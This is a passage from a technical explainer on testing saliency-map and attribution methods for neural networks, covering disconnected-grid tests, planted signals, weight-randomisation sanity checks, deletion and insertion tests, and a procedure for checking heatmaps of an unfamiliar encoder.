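We can also test in the other direction, by editing one hidden position and seeing which region changes in a picture rebuilt from the layer. This tests the information sense of correspondence, but it requires a trained inverse network, which can fill in plausible content that masks the edit. The network can also show content that was never in the photograph. When Rathjens and colleagues coloured a stop sign green, the pictures rebuilt from DETR's decoder showed it as red. The reconstruction also depends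 on how the inverse network is trained. One that they trained end to end gave DETR's reconstructions a greyish tone, which kept the squared error low, while a chain of separately trained modules gave stronger colours and more recognisable objects. Altering the input is therefore the better first test.

### Disconnected grids

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, turned ordinary trained classifiers into networks with partly known answers. They joined four photographs into a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They then tested the maps in three settings:

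- In GridPG, an earlier test, the network processes the whole grid, and the map for a class should mark the photograph of that class.
- In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so the other three cannot affect its score.
- In DiPart, each photograph has its own classifier but the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so neighbouring photographs can still have some influence.

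The localisation score is the share of the map's positive heat that falls on the correct photograph. A uniform map scores 25%.

A low score on GridPG doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. In one grid with two kinds of dog in opposite corners, occlusion showed that the second dog affected the first dog's score, so heat on the second dog was justified. DiFull rules out any such influence, so when Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners and computed the map for the top-left photograph, any heat on the other dog was an error.

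Grad-CAM highlighted both dogs. We can see why in a network with average pooling and a linear classifier. If each photograph covers $Z$ grid positions, the gradient for feature channel $k$ is $w_k/Z$ in the top-left corner and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the whole grid and applies the result, $w_k/(4Z)$, at every position, so it weights both dogs equally. If they activate the network equally and nothing else is highlighted, the localisation score is 50%. Layer-CAM, which weights each position by its own gradient, did not have this problem. Neither did the input-gradient methods, whose scores were nearly perfect.

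The ranking was different on GridPG. Grad-CAM located the right photograph well, while pixel-level maps were nearly as likely to put positive heat outside it as inside. Rao and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair, because Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network. When they also computed integrated gradients and gradient times input at the last convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. We should expect this for a ResNet, because summing gradient times activation over that layer's feature channels gives HiResCAM, which coincides with Grad-CAM there.

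They also made some pixel-level maps readable by blurring them, without using a hidden layer's grid. On the 11-layer version of VGG, an integrated-gradients map blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide located the right photograph in a 448 × 448-pixel grid better than Grad-CAM did. Blurring also helped gradient times input on this network, but not on a ResNet-18 or on a VGG with batch normalisation, a layer that recentres activations. Blurring lowered the DiFull scores slightly, because some heat leaked across the borders between photographs.

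A follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), extended the comparison to seven networks. Grad-CAM located the right photograph poorly except near the last layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every depth, but its rules, and so its success on DiFull, depend on how a network is written. One could build an equivalent network in which relevance reaches the disconnected photographs.

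Passing DiFull is only weak evidence that a map is valid. A map that scattered heat at random inside the correct photograph would score 100%, and so would one that put the heat for a dog's ear on its paw. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge how heat is distributed within a photograph. Failing is more informative, because it shows that the method can put heat on parts of the input that can't influence the output.

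A similar test for a vision transformer would stop all other tokens from attending to a chosen set of patches in every block. The class score then cannot depend on those patches, though their tokens still pass through the network. At the input to the last block, the score's gradients with respect to these tokens are zero. Grad-CAM may still highlight the patches, because it averages the gradients over all patches and applies that average to every patch's token.

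### Planting a signal

Testing the origin claim requires data in which we know where the signal is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes such a test for pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. The researchers trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and the maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

We could do the same with brain recordings. We would take recordings without the signal of interest, add a waveform to a few electrodes in half of them, and train a network to tell the two halves apart. Real background activity is useful because electrodes share noise, so suppressors can arise, which they could not in Ismail and colleagues' synthetic datasets.

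Testing a map requires two lists of correct answers, one of the electrodes that received the waveform and one of the electrodes whose readings affect the output. In the earlier two-electrode example, the noise electrode belongs only on the second list. A pattern should match the first list, and an input gradient should match the second. To test an existing encoder, we should freeze it and train only a new classifier on top, since retraining the encoder would give us a different network.

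### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the best-known test of saliency methods. It asks whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

1. Compute the map for a trained network and a photograph.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Move down the network, randomising one more layer or block each time, until no trained weights remain.
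4. Compare each new map with the original.

If randomising a network's weights hardly changes its map, we can't learn much about the trained network from the map. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on smaller networks and on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they randomised in 17 stages. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% accuracy on the training data, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

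Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when all the network's weights were randomized. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network.

For other methods, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than people usually report. On structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals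 as those of guided backpropagation.

### Why Grad-CAM passes and still marks the wrong place

Grad-CAM passed this test, yet it marked a strip of the picture that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network could not use. A small example shows how both can happen. A layer has two positions, and the next layer is connected only to the left one. The ears channel has activations (2, 4) and the whiskers channel has (3, 0):

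| Weights on the left position | Average gradients | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: ears 2, whiskers −1 | 1, −0.5 | (0.5, 4) |
| Random: ears −1, whiskers 2 | −0.5, 1 | (2, 0) |

The trained map puts eight times as much heat on the disconnected position as on the connected one. Randomising the weights reverses their order, so the map passes the test easily.

The test could not have caught this error. If a faulty program mirrors every heatmap from left to right, it mirrors both the trained network's map and the random network's map, so the rank correlation between them does not change. The same is true of any fixed shuffling of the positions. The test can detect whether a map changes with the weights, but not whether it highlights the right positions.

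Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule methods out, not to prove the remaining ones right. Recent papers often use the tests this way. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) both report randomisation results as evidence that their maps depend on the learned weights.

### Objections to randomisation tests

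Some researchers have also used the randomisation test to rank methods, assuming that a map that changes more is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did badly on the randomisation test. But when the researchers replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each picture with blurred copies, the same methods clearly outperformed input gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

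One explanation is that the test rewards noise. For each patch, SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the average values of the two maps, and the other compares how the maps vary within the patch:

$$\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)+\epsilon}{\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(B)+\epsilon}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two maps' values in the patch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent random noise, their covariance is about zero, so this factor, and therefore SSIM, is close to zero. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a method that ignores the network and returns fresh noise each time gets a nearly perfect score. Noisy gradients also score better for this reason.

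The other explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights. In a ResNet-34, the connections that skip layers preserve even more. After the researchers randomised one of its late layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. A faithful map should then change little, and the test would penalise it for that.

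Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the network's parameters. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomising those parameters changes the explanation, not to compare methods that pass.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that both guided backpropagation and input gradients passed on its two-object pictures. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), some measurements also depended on how the researchers randomised the weights.

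Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which they took up again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT avoids similarity measures and asks how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies it to satellite images, gives the formula as

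$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network's map})-\xi(\text{trained network's map})}{\xi(\text{trained network's map})}$$

where $\xi$ measures complexity. If $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, a rise from 4 to 5 gives a score of 0.25. These repairs address the problem of noise, but mirroring a map doesn't change its entropy, so Efficient MPRT cannot detect misplaced heat either.

The same 2025 study compares the maps for two classes on one picture, a useful quick check that attention rollout would fail.

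### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes parts of a picture, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the class score after each step. A good map should make the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with the whole picture removed and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better. Both tests score the finished overlay, so misplaced heat worsens the result whether it comes from the weighting or the enlargement.

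"Removing" a part means replacing it with something, and the choice can decide which map wins. Suppose that a classifier recognises one breed of dog by a white chest and a black nose. If $c$ and $n$ are the brightness of the chest and the nose, from 0 for black to 1 for white, let the score be

$$y=0.4\,c+0.6\,(1-n)$$

Our dog has $c=1$ and $n=0$, so its score is 1. One map ranks the chest first and another ranks the nose first. If we delete with black, the chest-first map gives scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.6, and the area under this curve is 0.7. The nose-first map gives 1, 1 and 0.6, because painting a black nose black has no effect. Its area is 0.9, so it loses. White reverses the result:

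| Fill | Deletion, chest first | Deletion, nose first | Insertion, chest first | Insertion, nose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Grey | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| White | 0.850 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.850 |

Deletion and insertion agree with each other in every row, so running both would not reveal the problem.

This classifier at least responds sensibly to every fill. A real network may not, and two networks that agree on every natural photograph could still give different deletion curves for the same map. The shape of the holes also affects the result. A noisy pixel-level map removes scattered pixels across the picture, while a Grad-CAM map removes a compact region. If scattered holes disrupt the network more, the noisy map may score better even though its pixels are not especially important.

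Binder and colleagues use a blurred copy of the picture as the fill because it removes texture but keeps the colours. They acknowledge that the modified pictures are still partly implausible and that different modifications give different measurements, as *Back to the Baseline* confirms.

We can run the deletion test with several fills and trust only the rankings that hold for all of them. As a control, we can also delete regions according to the map of a different photograph, which makes holes of a similar shape in unrelated places. If deleting regions according to our map lowers the score no more than the control does, the fall comes from the holes rather than from the loss of evidence.

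### A procedure for an unfamiliar encoder

Suppose that someone gives us an encoder and asks for heatmaps of its predictions. The tests suggest an order of work:

1. Identify the axes of the hidden layer from the code, not from the layer's shape. A layer of 257 × 1,024 may hold 256 patch tokens and a class token. But DETR's 100 object queries would also fit neatly into a square grid, and they have no places in the picture. For sensor data, check whether both time and the input channels still have an axis.
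2. Measure locality by altering one input region at a time, on the photographs or recordings that we want to explain. Record how often a position responds most to its own region, and check the positions under the hottest parts of the map separately.
3. Choose a method that fits the result and the question. If positions are local, HiResCAM avoids Grad-CAM's averaging error. If they aren't, use a method that scores the input directly. If the question is where a signal originates, use patterns.
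4. Run a known-answer test by disconnecting a region or planting a signal. Add a randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check, and deletion with several fills.
5. Report the choices from the earlier list for transformers, along with the locality results, the fills and any test that the map failed.

These results call for different responses:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| No hidden axis follows the input | Abandon the overlay |
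| Hot positions respond more to distant regions than to their own | Abandon the overlay |
| Positions respond to their own neighbourhood but not to one square in particular | Draw the map at that coarser scale |
| The method marks a disconnected region | Change the weighting and test again |
| The map stays the same when the whole network is random | Abandon the method |
| The map does no better than the control in deletion | Don't claim that it shows what the output depends on |

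When the positions aren't local, we could try to repair the map by moving the heat to where it belongs. The table of responses $D$ gives a simple rule for sharing out each position's heat $L_p$:

$$L'_q=\sum_p L_p\,\frac{D_{pq}}{\sum_{r}D_{pr}}$$

In the three-token example, a heat of 10 on token 3 would become 4 on square 1, 4 on square 2 and 2 on square 3. This redistribution corrects only the place error. It treats everything a token responds to as equally relevant to the class, so the new map needs its own known-answer test.

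There is no agreed threshold for how local the positions must be, and an average over the grid can mislead. For example, if 95% of an encoder's tokens respond mostly to their own patches but most of the heat falls on the other 5%, the encoder may still be unsuitable for an overlay.
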